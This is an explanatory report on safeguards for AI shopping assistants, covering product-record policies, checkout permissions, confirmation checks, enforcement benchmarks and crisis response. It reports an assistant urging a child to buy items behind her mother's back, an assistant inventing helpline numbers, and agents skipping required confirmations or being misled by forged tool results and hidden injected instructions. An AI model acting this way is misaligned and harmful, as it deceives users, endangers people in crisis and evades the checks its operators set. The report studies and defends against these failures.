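warning:        "Must be installed by a licensed electrician"
assistant_may:  describe, link, add_to_cart
do_not_explain: fitting, wiring
```

When a search returns the plug, ordinary code reads the record and prints the warning on the product card. The model can't omit or soften the warning, which is the same whichever model the router has chosen. The same code blocks any cart call that the record doesn't permit. Finally, a guardrail checks the draft reply for instructions on fitting or wiring.

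A system prompt is still the right place for general guidance, such as asking about the intended use when a request is unclear, but it is a poor place for the whole policy. The delivery agents that Zheng and colleagues tested broke some rules in their prompt, and a prompt can't hold a separate warning for each of 100,000 products. Warnings based on product data depend on someone entering the data correctly, so a plug misfiled under garden tools gets no warning.

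The table applies such a policy to five products in a fictional shop. "Do not recommend" means the assistant doesn't suggest or link to the product, although the customer can still find it in the ordinary shop. "Do not sell through the assistant" also blocks the cart and checkout tools.

| Product | Usual response | Fact that changes it | New response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave oven | Sell | The customer plans to use metal trays | Sell with a warning |
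| Replacement plug | Sell with a warning | The customer wants it for a job they can't legally do | Do not recommend; refer the job to an electrician |
| Household cleaner | Sell with the label's warning | The customer wants to mix it with another cleaner | Do not recommend |
| Kitchen knife | Sell, with the shop's usual age check | The customer has threatened someone | Do not sell through the assistant |
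| Climbing rope | Sell | The customer has disclosed distress | Do not sell through the assistant |

In every row, the decision depends on something the customer said, so the code needs information from the conversation as well as the product record.

### What Bunnings has published

Bunnings' published terms for Buddy cover the customer's conduct much more than the assistant's. Customers may use Buddy to find products, get DIY information and check stock, but must not use it in a harmful or illegal way. They should check its guidance with professionals, and they rely on its answers at their own risk. The terms don't list dangerous combinations or products that Buddy must not recommend, and they have no rule about licensed work. In its launch statement, Bunnings promised "clear guardrails" without describing them. Bunnings may well have a detailed internal policy, but people outside the company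 can't read it or test Buddy against it.

A full list of blocked combinations would be a guide to dangerous mixtures, which is a reason to keep it private. That reason doesn't apply to a list of categories or a sentence on how the assistant handles licensed work.

A disclaimer is a poor substitute for a policy, partly because it may not protect the retailer. Gal recounts how Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a refund that didn't exist. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the tribunal held the airline responsible. Inside Retail extends the same principle to safety advice under Australian consumer law, and Bunnings acknowledges in its terms that it can't exclude that law's guarantees.

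### When the policy blocks too much

Detailed rules take a long time to write, so a retailer in a hurry may prefer to block whole categories of questions. Suppose a hardware shop's assistant gets 1,000 questions a month about electrical products, of which 980 concern purchases or jobs that anyone may do and 20 concern work that requires a licence. Blocking the category would turn away 49 harmless questions for each one that needed a referral.

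Now suppose the shop uses a filter that recognises the task. It catches 18 of the 20 and wrongly stops 49 of the others (5%), or fewer than three false alarms for each correct referral. The two customers it misses may get instructions they shouldn't have, but they still see the warning on the product card. These numbers are invented, and a retailer would have to measure its own.

An assistant that refers every electrical question to a tradesperson would send Queensland customers to an electrician for harmless jobs that the law leaves to them. Replacing the drive belt in a washing machine isn't electrical work under the state's rules, and neither is fitting an electric oven into a cabinet without connecting it. Some ceiling fans and light fittings are made for customers to install themselves. According to WorkSafe Queensland's *Prescribed Electrical Equipment*, the state changed its legal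 definition in 2024 so that people could keep doing safe everyday tasks without a licence, such as plugging an appliance into a socket.

Tradespeople have the opposite complaint, because the assistant tells them to consult someone in their own trade. Claiming to be an electrician isn't enough to lift the restriction, since anyone can type that. Bunnings has a separate app for trade customers, PowerPass, and plans to use Buddy's technology to improve its service for them, though Crozier reports that Elliott did not explain exactly how. A trade account would be better evidence than a remark in a chat, but a carpenter with an account has no more right to replace that plug than a homeowner, so the shop would have to check for an electrical licence.

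For cooks and climbers, the main risk is a filter that reacts to words or products without their context. A baker may ask what water temperature kills yeast. A climber choosing a rope may mention falling and death because they want to climb safely. How much a false alarm disrupts shopping also depends on the shop. If the assistant is a small icon in the corner, a cook can still use the search box when the assistant refuses to help them buy a knife. On Amazon, where the assistant answers in the search bar, a restriction is much more disruptive.

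Strict rules are easiest to justify for dangerous instructions, because wrong advice about wiring can kill an unlicensed customer, while a mistaken refusal delays an electrician by a few minutes. The case for withholding ordinary products from everyone is much weaker, since buyers can get them elsewhere. Even a correct refusal can backfire if the customer then finds a video with no warnings. The assistant should therefore explain its refusals. For the extension cord, it can say in one sentence that Queensland requires a licensed electrician for this job because a badly wired plug can electrocute the next person who uses it.

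## Who may buy what: tool permissions, confirmation and shared accounts

In May 2026 Sara Morrow, a mother in Salt Lake City, told the local broadcaster KSL that Rufus had encouraged her nine-year-old daughter to shop behind her back. According to KSL's report, *Utah mom says chatbot tried to turn her daughter against her*, the girl was using the assistant to find things for a wish list, mostly 3D-printed dragons, when Morrow told her to put the tablet away. The assistant then told the girl to "Sneak in and buy those mystery animals before mom shuts it down." In another message, it wished her luck in sneaking past her mother.

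KSL quotes the assistant's messages but not the girl's, so readers can't tell how much of the plan was her own idea. The article doesn't include a reply from Amazon about the exchange or mention a completed order.

Children in another home got further with Alexa+. A writer for Tom's Guide describes how they talked to the assistant and, within seconds, had a harmless extension that plays fart noises running on every Alexa device in the house.

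Tool permissions could have kept the Utah girl from placing an order, but they could not have stopped the assistant from telling her to deceive her mother, because that message did its harm as soon as she read it. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) measured this limit in *LEANGUARD* with software that checks every tool call. In simulated customer-service and travel conversations, attacks whose harm lay in the text of the reply succeeded 41.0% of the time without the software and 30.2% with it.

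### Limits that don't depend on the conversation

The simplest control is to give the assistant no checkout tool. It can still recommend products, but the customer has to press the buy button. A cautious retailer can remove the cart tool too.

Sankar and colleagues tested an extreme version of this in seven simulated fields. Their agents could read public data and the customer's own records but couldn't change anything. The success rate of direct attacks, in which the user gives the harmful instruction, fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the agents completed only 12.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 53.1%. In telecoms, where ordinary tasks rarely require a change, the completion rate stayed at about 75%.

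A shop would probably lose less than most of these fields by removing the checkout tool, because most customers can finish a purchase with a tap. Customers who are blind or partially sighted may find it harder. In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) asked four blind or partially sighted people to try everyday web tasks, including shopping, both with a browser agent and with only a screen reader. Participants completed 40% of the tasks with the agent and 25% without it, and took 42 seconds per task instead of 217. The sample is tiny, but these customers would probably lose the most if a shop removed the tool for everyone.

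Spending and quantity limits are less drastic. They need a running total for the account that includes orders still being processed. If an account with a $100 daily limit has spent $60, two $30 orders sent at the same moment would each look acceptable but together bring the total to $120. The software that Sankar and colleagues built avoids this by recording an order before it runs the tool, so the check on the second order would include the first. Such limits work well against fraud and bulk buying but do little for a customer in distress, who may need only one cheap item.

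Age and account checks depend on the shop knowing who is placing the order. Amazon lets a household set up profiles for two adults and four children under 13, and requires a date of birth for each child. It blocks voice shopping by default on devices in Amazon Kids mode. Teenagers can have their own login, and parents can approve each order or set automatic approvals. Automatic approval is convenient, but it is not a safeguard because no adult reviews the order.

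All of these controls fail if a child picks up a device that is logged in to a parent's account. KSL doesn't say whose account the Utah girl was using. A passcode works better on a shared device because it doesn't depend on which profile is active. According to Tom's Guide, parents can turn off voice purchasing on Alexa+ or protect it with a four-digit code, but this leaves shopping by phone and browser open. A family that sets the code on a speaker may assume that it also covers their tablet.

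Product restrictions come from the content policy. Restrictions that apply to every customer are more suitable for knives or pesticides than for an ordinary product such as rope.

### What a confirmation catches

In their field study, Peng and colleagues used a safety prompt from a public collection of system prompts to keep a browser agent from fully automating risky tasks such as checking out an order. The prompt requires the agent to ask for confirmation before the last step of any task with outside effects, including a purchase, and includes the instruction "Do not confirm before adding items to a cart". The agent worked on many websites and did not belong to a retailer, but Amazon's assistant handles reorders similarly. When a customer types "Order the hiking boots and poles I browsed yesterday", it adds them to the cart for the customer to review before checkout.

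The assistant can reasonably add items to the cart without confirmation, because a customer can remove them at no cost, and people who have to approve every item will probably soon press "yes" without reading. This works less well on a shared account, where a child may add a toy on Tuesday and a parent may pay for it on Friday along with forty groceries. The final screen should therefore mark each item the assistant added and show which conversation it came from.

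A confirmation catches a mistake only if the customer can see the mistake. In the field study, 13% of the requests that the agent could carry out had several equally good answers, such as two drinks at the same lowest price, and the agent simply picked one. In interviews, the researchers found that participants had been unaware of the alternatives in 95% of these cases. Asking the customer to confirm the chosen drink would not have revealed the other one. Morae, the agent that Peng and colleagues then built, pauses earlier and describes the options. In a test with ten blind or partially sighted people, participants completed more tasks with Morae than with the comparison agents and made choices closer to their preferences.

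A retailer that wants a confirmation every time also has to make the checkout code require it, because a model may not follow an instruction to ask. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, tested a retail agent whose system prompt told it to get the customer's approval before changing an order. They added code to block calls that broke the policy, and 84% of the 208 calls it blocked were changes without the required confirmation. Zheng and colleagues had a similar rule for payments in Risky-Bench, and forged tool results led agents to break it.

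The software also has to check each action against exactly what the customer approved. In the system that Sankar and colleagues built, an approval covers one action with the details the customer saw, and it can be used only once. If a customer approves buying one rope and the model then changes the quantity to three, the approval no longer matches and the software has to request a new one.

A shop can require a separate "yes" for each change or let one "yes" cover several announced changes. Yu and colleagues found that the unguarded retail agent broke the rules in 30.8% of its changes under the stricter requirement and 13.6% under the looser one. For an ordinary shop, one approval for the whole displayed basket is enough if nothing changes afterwards.

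None of this helps when the customer wants the harmful product. Suppose that in 1,000 orders, the assistant has picked the wrong product or quantity in 20, a child is using a parent's account in 5, and a customer who has disclosed suicidal thoughts wants the product for self-harm in 2. A clear confirmation screen might catch 18 of the 20 mistakes. It will probably catch none of the children's orders if the child sees the screen, but all 5 if the parent is asked instead and refuses. It will catch neither of the last two orders, because those customers intend to buy the product and will confirm.

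Confirmation checks whether an order matches what the customer wants, so it doesn't screen out a customer in crisis, who does want the order. Rewording the question may make some people hesitate, but that benefit comes from the delay, and a shop that wants a delay should build one deliberately.

### A check that returns allow, hold or block

A check outside the model can combine these controls. The version below runs before the checkout tool. "Allow" lets the tool run, "block" rejects the call, and "hold" delays it until someone supplies what is missing, such as a passcode or an approval.

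```
check(product, account, amount, state):
  if any input is missing:                               return block
  if product.category in state.restricted:               return block
  if product.minimum_age > account.verified_age:         return block
  if account.spent_today + amount > account.limit:       return hold
  if state.possible_child and not state.passcode_given:  return hold
  if state.approved != (product.id, amount):             return hold
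  return allow
```

The `state` holds a few facts from the conversation, such as the categories the shop has restricted after someone disclosed distress. Other software has to set it, and crisis handling includes how that software should respond to a disclosure.

In the rope conversation, the product is a $12 rope, the account belongs to an adult, and the purchase is well within the spending limit. The product, account and amount are the same in every row of the table.

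| What happened in the conversation | What the state contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The customer mentioned runner beans and said "order it" | No restriction, no approval | Hold, and the page asks the customer to confirm |
| The same customer pressed "confirm" | No restriction, matching approval | Allow |
| The customer disclosed suicidal thoughts, then asked for the rope | Rope's category restricted | Block |
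| The customer disclosed them, then said the rope was for a tent | Rope's category still restricted | Block |
| The software missed the disclosure, and the customer confirmed | No restriction, matching approval | Allow |

The last row shows the main weakness, which is that the code always follows its rules but cannot detect when the state is wrong. The fourth row shows the drawback of a firm rule, since the customer may be telling the truth about the tent.

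The check would not have changed what Rufus did in Futurism's test, because Rufus only supplied links. To cover that case, the shop has to compare search results with the restricted categories before displaying any products. The same comparison should run before any call to the cart tool, and in the code that carries out scheduled and price-triggered purchases, on the day they fall due.

In the Utah case, the result depends on `possible_child`. Without that line, a child on a parent's account would pass the age check, press "confirm" and get the toy. The assistant itself wrote about getting past the girl's mother, which was an obvious clue that the user might be a child. A retailer can act on even weak clues here because an adult flagged by mistake only has to type four digits. Mistakenly restricting someone who seemed to disclose distress is more intrusive, so it needs better evidence.

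The first line of the check makes it fail closed, so it refuses when information is missing. Sankar and colleagues designed their software the same way. In a shop, a fault in the system that stores the conversation state would stop every purchase through the assistant. This is tolerable because customers could still use the ordinary checkout. If the check instead allowed requests when information was missing, the same fault would lift every restriction without anyone noticing.

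### What the checks cost in completed tasks

Three studies from 2026 used the simulated shops and airlines of tau²-bench to test whether such checks block honest customers. Two are the studies by Yu and colleagues and by Sankar and colleagues. The third, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), tested FORGE, which checks each tool call against rules written in a logic language. The FORGE agents used Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the other two studies used smaller, openly available models. The table shows the share of tasks that the agents completed in a single attempt.

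| Source of the check | Setting | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* | Retail | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Yu and colleagues | Retail | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* | Airline | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Yu and colleagues | Airline | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Sankar and colleagues, reason given for each refusal | Retail, airline and telecoms | 72.7% | 70.9% |
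| Sankar and colleagues, no reason given | Retail, airline and telecoms | 72.7% | 68.9% |

The retail differences are small, and the 2.2-point loss that Yu and colleagues measured could be due to chance. But the share of order changes that broke the policy fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. Their check took about three millionths of a second per decision, which a customer would not notice.

Sankar and colleagues report that unguarded agents made at least 33 tool calls that the rules forbade, while guarded agents made none. The design guarantees zero forbidden calls, but only under the rules that the researchers had turned into code. When a language model checked the same conversations against the full written policy, it flagged 9.7% of the unguarded ones and 6.5% of the guarded ones, though some of those flags were wrong.

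Blocking an agent's actions can help it finish more tasks, as it did for the airlines. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) explains that a forbidden action can alter the records in ways the agent can't repair. If code refuses the action, the agent can still do the right thing. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) found a similar gain with another set of airline rules. Its check refused 33 calls, 14 of them cancellations that the customer wasn't entitled to, and raised the success rate by 15 percentage points.

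These gains depend on how the benchmark defines success. In tau²-bench, refusing an invalid cancellation is correct, so a check that blocks one raises the score. A shop that counts only completed sales would record every refusal as a loss, including a refusal to sell rope to a customer in crisis.

Stricter rules can reduce task success far more. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, replayed recorded tool calls with deliberate faults and misuse added. Their strictest rules prevented 68.1% of violations, up from none, but task success fell from 35.6% to 6.7%. FORGE shows that the choice of rule matters even when the enforcement software stays the same. On a benchmark of attacks hidden in documents and messages, the agent completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks with no such rule, 33.2% under a rule against any important action after it had read untrusted text, and 62.5% under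 a more specific rule that checked whether the user had requested the action and where its target came from. Shopping assistants constantly read customer reviews, which are untrusted text, so the broad rule would prevent most sales.

### Turning a written policy into code

Translating the policy into rules can introduce errors. When Yu and colleagues had a language model draft the rules, it turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had logged in. This included the two tools that the agent needed to identify the customer, so no conversation could have got past that point. In a test without their automatic checks for such faults, three of the five retail rules could not work.

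Missing rules are harder to spot than faulty ones. Of the 40 forbidden changes that still got through in retail, 21 broke two parts of the policy that nobody had turned into code, and most of the others were made without confirmation. The confirmation rule covered several tools but not the one for changing a customer's address. A shop could easily make the same mistake by restricting a category in the cart tool but forgetting scheduled purchases.

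A check can also do harm if it lacks the context of the conversation. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) compared code that saw only the tool call with a second language model that read the whole conversation. In its airline tests, about two thirds of the policy's requirements depended on what had happened in the conversation, such as whether the agent had offered insurance. Without a check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all four attempts on 72% of the tasks. The code lowered this to 58% because it blocked too many legitimate changes, while the second model raised it to 78%. When a version of the second model could not see the dialogue, none of the 104 runs that required a change succeeded.

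Yu and colleagues built their own version of such a reader and found that it made conversations take 74% longer, with no significant difference in quality from their code. A reader is also a language model, so it can misjudge a customer just as the assistant can. The pseudocode above is a compromise in which software reads the conversation once, when it sets the state, and ordinary code enforces the result at every call. Keyword lists can do the reading with little compute, but Kang and colleagues point out that they fail when people phrase things differently, and few people in distress use the expected words.

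Sankar and colleagues found that agents often repeated a blocked call if they got no reason for the refusal. When the software named the broken rule and gave a hint, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and the share of refused actions that agents went on to complete by meeting the missing requirement rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Such feedback is useful when a confirmation is missing or an order exceeds the spending limit. But after a shopper discloses distress, it would be dangerous for the assistant to treat the refusal as a problem to solve and look for a similar product. The model should then be told that no alternative is acceptable, and the restriction should cover the whole product category in case the model tries one anyway.

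### The four customers and the ordinary shop page

The next table shows how each control applies to each of the four kinds of customer. The entries are judgments about how the controls work, since no study has tested all of them in a shop.

| Control | Customer in distress | Customer who wants to harm someone | Child on a parent's account | Customer cheating the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checkout tool | No; the links remain | No; the links remain | Only if the child can't check out alone | Stops orders through the assistant, not false refund claims |
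| Spending and quantity limits | Rarely | Only bulk purchases | Only large orders | Limits the loss |
| Age and account checks | No | Only for age-restricted products | Yes, if the child has a separate profile | Yes, for other people's accounts |
| Product restrictions for everyone | Only for listed products | Only for listed products | Only for listed products | Rarely |
| Confirmation by the person typing | No | No | No | No |
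| Approval or passcode from the account holder | No; usually the same person | No; usually the same person | Yes | Only if the account is someone else's |
| Check that uses the conversation state | Yes, if the software noticed the disclosure | Only if the customer revealed the purpose | Yes, if the software noticed a clue | Only with the order records |
| **Still possible on the ordinary shop page** | Search for the product and buy it | Search for the product and buy it | Buy with the stored card, unless the account needs a passcode | Anything that the shop's fraud checks miss |

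A customer whom the assistant refuses can close the chat, search for the product by name and have it delivered just as quickly. The refusal only stops the shop from recommending the product.

A retailer could close this gap by running the check in the shop-wide checkout code. For children this is a modest step, since a passcode at checkout treats every order alike and reveals nothing about anyone. Applying a distress check there is a much bigger step, because a remark in a chat would then limit what an adult can buy anywhere in the shop, and a false alarm would leave that customer unable to buy the product there. A retailer that extends the distress check this way should restrict fewer categories than it does in the chat and let the customer discuss the restriction with a person.

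## What to do when a shopper is in crisis: helplines, holds and human staff

Many of the helpline numbers Rufus gave Futurism's reporters were invented. Several had too many digits, and one led only to an automated error message. Rufus attributed them to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, a name the service dropped in 2022. A customer who works up the courage to call and hears an error message may not look for another number.

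Any shop should start with what Rufus began showing only after the test, apparently a prewritten message with the correct number, 988.

### Stored contacts instead of generated ones

A language model produces a phone number like any other text, by adding one likely piece after another. Although a sympathetic sentence can still work with an odd word in it, one wrong digit makes a phone number useless. An invented number of the right length could be worse than the ones Rufus gave, because it might reach a stranger.

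Models also tend to default to American helplines. Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* describes a study of how chatbots respond to a user at risk of suicide. Most of the chatbots gave US helpline numbers, and only just over half gave the right number after the researchers entered their location. The study covered 29 chatbots and rated none of the responses adequate, according to Scienceline.

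A shop can avoid both problems by keeping a short record for each country, which ordinary code prints on the page:

```
country:       United States
name:          988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline
call_or_text:  988
checked_by:    customer safety team, monthly
if_missing:    show the emergency number and alert the team
```

The code has to choose which country's helpline to show, and a delivery address is a poor guide when someone is travelling or sending a gift abroad. The country of the shop's website is a reasonable default if the message includes a link for people in other countries.

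Stored helpline text also goes out of date, so someone at the shop has to call the numbers regularly to check that they still work. The San Francisco Standard's *Crisis hotlines are getting wiped out* (2025) reported that the US government had ended 988's specialised service for LGBTQ+ young people, and that a Californian support line was about to lose 80% of its state funding.

The assistant should also use the same record to answer follow-up questions, since Rufus couldn't say whom to contact when a reporter asked. ChatGPT had a similar problem with Trusted Contact, an optional feature that alerts a person the user has chosen if the system detects a serious safety risk. NPR (2026) reported that when a producer asked ChatGPT's voice version about the feature, it first suggested that she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI said the feature didn't yet work by voice, which may partly explain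 the answer. A shop can avoid this confusion by showing the stored contacts again whenever a customer asks about help.

### From detection to normal service

The table sets out a full response to a clear disclosure of distress. If the sign is weak or ambiguous, the shop should show only the message.

| Step | What triggers it | Who decides | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Each new message, read with the earlier ones | Software | It misses a hint or flags a joke |
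| Stop recommending | A clear disclosure | Code, using the restricted categories | The list omits a product, or the page still shows its card |
| Show the message | Any sign, even a weak one | Code, using the stored contacts | The number is wrong or belongs to another country |
| Hold the cart | A restricted product in the basket or in a scheduled purchase | Checkout code | The hold also stops groceries |
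| Offer a human | A clear disclosure, or a request from the customer | The customer, or a trained manager if a life is in immediate danger | Nobody is on duty |
| Record | Any hold or contact with staff | A policy written in advance | The marketing department uses the record |
| Return to normal service | The restriction expires, or trained staff lift it | Code or staff | It happens too early, or never |

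The shop has to stop recommending products before it shows the helpline message, or the customer may see a helpline number above a row of product cards. According to Axios, Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users in mental health crises. It found that models increasingly combined help and harm in one response, for example by urging the user to seek support while supplying the harmful material they had asked for.

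The helpline message should appear immediately, with a number the customer can tap. *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* found that only three of seven chatbots gave a specific helpline number. In two of those three, the number came two messages after the user had indicated suicidal thoughts and had no link for calling it.

Helpline details should stay visible in a fixed panel beside the chat, so that the shopper can still see them if the assistant stops mentioning them. In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations in which clinicians had written the user's messages. They then examined a sample of conversations where a model had recognised the crisis but missed a recommended step for getting help. In 21% of the longer conversations in that sample, the model had mentioned a source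 of help earlier but left it out of its final reply.

One model in the study returned no text in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a safety filter. The filter blocked 34.2% of the conversations where the user became increasingly agitated, but only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. A retailer that builds on someone else's model may not control such a filter, so its own code should show the stored message whenever the reply is empty.

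Holding the cart means delaying the restricted products while the rest of the order goes ahead. The delay gives a suicidal crisis time to ease. In *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (Frances, 2025), the psychologist Ursula Whiteside explains that people in a suicidal crisis don't realise they are unlikely to feel this strongly in a few days, or even a few hours. The main danger of a hold is that an automatic email saying "your order is on hold for your safety" goes to the account holder, who may be the customer's parent or partner. The explanation should therefore appear only in the chat.

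### A million invented conversations

All of these steps depend on detecting when a shopper discloses a crisis. When disclosures are rare, even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms.

Suppose shoppers disclose distress in 100 of 1,000,000 conversations. A detector that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest would flag 95 real disclosures and about 5,000 other conversations, so about 1.9% of its flags would be correct.

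OpenAI has estimated how common suicidal signs are among ChatGPT's weekly users. If disclosures to the shopping assistant were as common, there would be 1,500, and 22% of the detector's flags would be right. Shoppers probably disclose distress much less often. If there were only 100 disclosures, the detector could wrongly flag at most about one conversation in 10,500 for half its flags to be right.

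A second, stricter check can examine only the flagged conversations. It could be a stronger model that reads the whole conversation, or a plain question to the customer. Suppose it confirms 80% of the real disclosures and 2% of the false alarms:

| Stage | Real disclosures flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| After the second check | 76 | 100 | 43% |

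The second check misses 19 people in distress, but they have already seen the helpline message if the shop showed it after the first flag.

Whether a flag is good enough depends on what the shop does with it. Let *p* be the probability that the flag is right, *B* the benefit of acting when it is, and *C* the cost of acting when it isn't. Acting is worthwhile on average if

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means *p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

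Suppose a correct response does 100 units of good and an unneeded message does 1 unit of harm. A message is then justified when more than 1% of flags are right, which the first detector achieves. If an unneeded block or call from staff does 30 units of harm, more than 23% of flags must be right, and the shop reaches that level only after the second check. A customer who types an unmistakable statement of intent shouldn't have to wait for a second check, because that statement is already strong evidence.

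Amazon said more than 300 million shoppers used Rufus in 2025, according to The Daily Upside's *Amazon Retires Shopping Chatbot Rufus, Handing Role to Alexa Instead*. If each of them had one conversation that year, the invented rates would produce about 4,200 flags a day, of which 78 would be correct. Amazon could afford staff to contact all 4,200 people, but more than 4,100 of them would get a worrying call over something like a remark about a crime novel.

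### How well models detect a crisis

Real detectors may do worse than the invented one. *InvisibleBench* (2025), a test for AI used in caregiving relationships, reports that four models detected an average of 36.9% of explicit crisis statements and 13.8% of indirect ones. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, detected 58.3% and 31.2%. These are provisional results from 17 scenarios, with a language model as the judge. Gemini-3.8-Flash reached a much higher 96–98% on openly suicidal posts in *CompAIssionate Other*, so detection rates depend on the model and the material.

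*InvisibleBench* concludes that real systems need fixed rules for routing a crisis. Such rules make the response reliable once the software detects signs of a crisis, but they don't help it detect those signs in an indirect remark.

A fixed list of crisis words can also flag harmless messages. *From Needs Assessment to Pre-Trial Specification* describes CARES-MDD, a chatbot for people with depression in Hong Kong that suspends its normal replies and shows a static screen of hotlines when a user types certain terms, including "death" and "giving up". This caution makes sense in a service for patients with depression, but a supermarket assistant using the same list would interrupt a customer who mentions giving up sugar.

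*CRADLE Bench* (2025) shows a tradeoff between missed cases and false alarms. It measures recall, the share of real cases a model finds, and precision, the share of its flags that are right. For active, ongoing suicidal thoughts, Qwen2.5-32B had a recall of 96% and a precision of 73%, while Qwen3-8B had a recall of 56% and a precision of 88%. A shop would want a model like Qwen2.5-32B for showing a message and one like Qwen3-8B for confirming a hold.

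A precision of 73% in a benchmark doesn't mean that 73% of a shop's alarms would be right, because crises are far more common in benchmarks than in shops. A retailer needs to know how often the detector flags ordinary conversations. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) notes that most evaluations don't report sensitivity (or recall) and specificity (the share of ordinary cases correctly left alone) at clinically meaningful thresholds. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, add that there is almost no research on live detection in chatbots that the public uses. A retailer can measure its own false alarms by running the detector on past conversations, though that requires reading some of them.

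### Whether crisis messages lead people to help

There is only weak evidence that a helpline message changes what people do. *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?* (Cheng and Yom-Tov, 2019) analysed ten months of suicide-related searches on Bing and Google in the United States, Britain, Hong Kong and Taiwan. It found no link between seeing a helpline notice and a change in later suicide searches. But the study didn't measure calls, and someone who calls a helpline may well search again.

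Zuromski and colleagues, who work at the American helpline Crisis Text Line, describe interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. None reported using a crisis line that the chatbot had suggested, and some found the suggestion itself distressing. In their review, they found no research on whether young people use the services that chatbots recommend.

Referrals from people look more promising. *krisenchat* is a German-language service where children and young adults chat with counsellors. *The Impact of a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service on Further Help-Seeking* reports that, of 247 users whom the counsellors had referred elsewhere, 120 (48.6%) said they had contacted the recommended service or person. But these users had already sought help, which makes them quite different from people who came to buy something.

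If messages rarely help, the earlier threshold rises. Suppose a correctly shown message is worth 10 units instead of 100. The shop would then need 9% of its flags to be right, but only 1.9% of the first detector's flags are. A less disruptive message, such as a single line below the ordinary answer with a number to tap, might do only a tenth of a unit of harm when shown by mistake, which would bring the threshold back to 1%. The shop could then show the full panel only after a clear disclosure.

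The message is worth showing even if its effect is small, because fewer than half of people contemplating suicide seek professional help before an attempt, according to research cited in *The Effect of Explicit Suicide Language in Engagement*. But a shop shouldn't treat the message as a complete response.

### What shop staff can do

Staff can have a role even though they are not clinicians. Employers of other non-clinicians, such as passport examiners and debt collectors, have had to plan for conversations with people in crisis. One in four frontline staff hears a disclosure of suicidal thoughts each year, according to Money Advice Trust's *Suicide First Aid Training*, which is aimed at essential services.

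HM Passport Office's *Suicide and self-harm* (2025) gives British passport staff a six-point plan. They should take the threat seriously, bring in a manager or colleague, find out what the customer intends, suggest support such as the Samaritans, call the emergency services if danger is imminent, and write a report. They should also avoid putting the customer on hold, and explain why if they have to.

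*Banks' role in suicide prevention* (Bond, 2026) describes BLAKE, a protocol that banks commonly use: breathe, listen, acknowledge, keep the customer safe, escalate. Keeping the customer safe includes not ending the conversation abruptly. A British desk aide for call handlers, *FOI248 Response Document 8 Desk Aide*, has a separate response for callers who are distressed but have no immediate plans. The handler encourages the caller to talk to someone who can help, and a colleague stays with the handler.

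None of this guidance was written for online shops, and some of it needs changing. The Passport Office tells staff always to assume that customers who threaten to harm themselves will do it. That rule is sensible when the threat is made to a person, but applying it to automatic flags would mean wrongly treating thousands of people as suicidal. According to the guidance, intent is also especially hard to judge in writing, and most shopping chats are written. Shop staff would have to ask where the customer is before calling an ambulance, because the stored address may be wrong.

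Staff may be unable to follow a procedure even when one exists. Bond cites 2017 research in which 37% of debt collection staff felt they had too little training on suicidal customers, and 25% would have been unsure what to do. Specialist teams with too few people can also leave customers waiting, so a retailer that offers "talk to someone now" may be unable to keep that promise.

A shop without trained staff should connect the customer directly to a crisis service. Bond distinguishes giving out a number from a "warm referral", where staff help the customer make the transition. Someone who has just managed to explain everything once may find it too much to repeat it to a stranger. The crisis service has to agree to this arrangement and have enough counsellors. Bond warns that such services often struggle to meet demand. A retailer that sends them customers should therefore help pay for the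 work.

Staff who help a shopper in crisis need support too. Both Bond and the Passport Office call for a conversation with the employee afterwards. For outsourced chat workers who handle several customers at once, support would also mean taking them off their other chats while they help the shopper and giving them a break when that chat ends.

### Privacy, coldness and silence

Shoppers have good reason to object to a shop that monitors their mental state. The assistant already processes every message to answer it, so detecting a crisis doesn't require reading anything more, but it does create new and very sensitive information about the customer. *Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents* found that one therapy chatbot used what people told it to produce personalised advertising, and a retailer has an even stronger incentive to do this.

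The Passport Office keeps the details of a threat out of the system that issues passports, and a shop should likewise keep them out of the customer's profile. The office has to keep its reports until further notice because the Home Office has suspended the destruction of sensitive records. A shop should instead set a date for deleting its reports on contact with staff, and let only a few trained people read them.

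Bond wants banks to go further and look for signs of risk in transactions, such as a sudden fall in income, so they can offer support early. Some British banks already do this for gambling. Bond accepts that doing the same for suicide risk would need research into what customers want and advice from people who have been suicidal. The case for monitoring shopping data is weaker, because a purchase is much poorer evidence of a person's state of mind than months of missed bills, so a shop should act only on what customers write to the assistant.

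A refusal may also make a lonely person feel worse. Michigan Public quotes Vaile Wright, a psychologist at the American Psychological Association, as saying that people turn to chatbots partly because they feel they are a burden to others. A fixed message followed by silence could confirm that feeling. In the study by Rein and colleagues, the median model met 85.2% of the criteria for compassion but only 70.3% of those for practical sources of help. This suggests letting the model keep talking while ordinary code supplies the contacts. The model's replies still need testing, since the median score for calming a crisis was only 46.0%.

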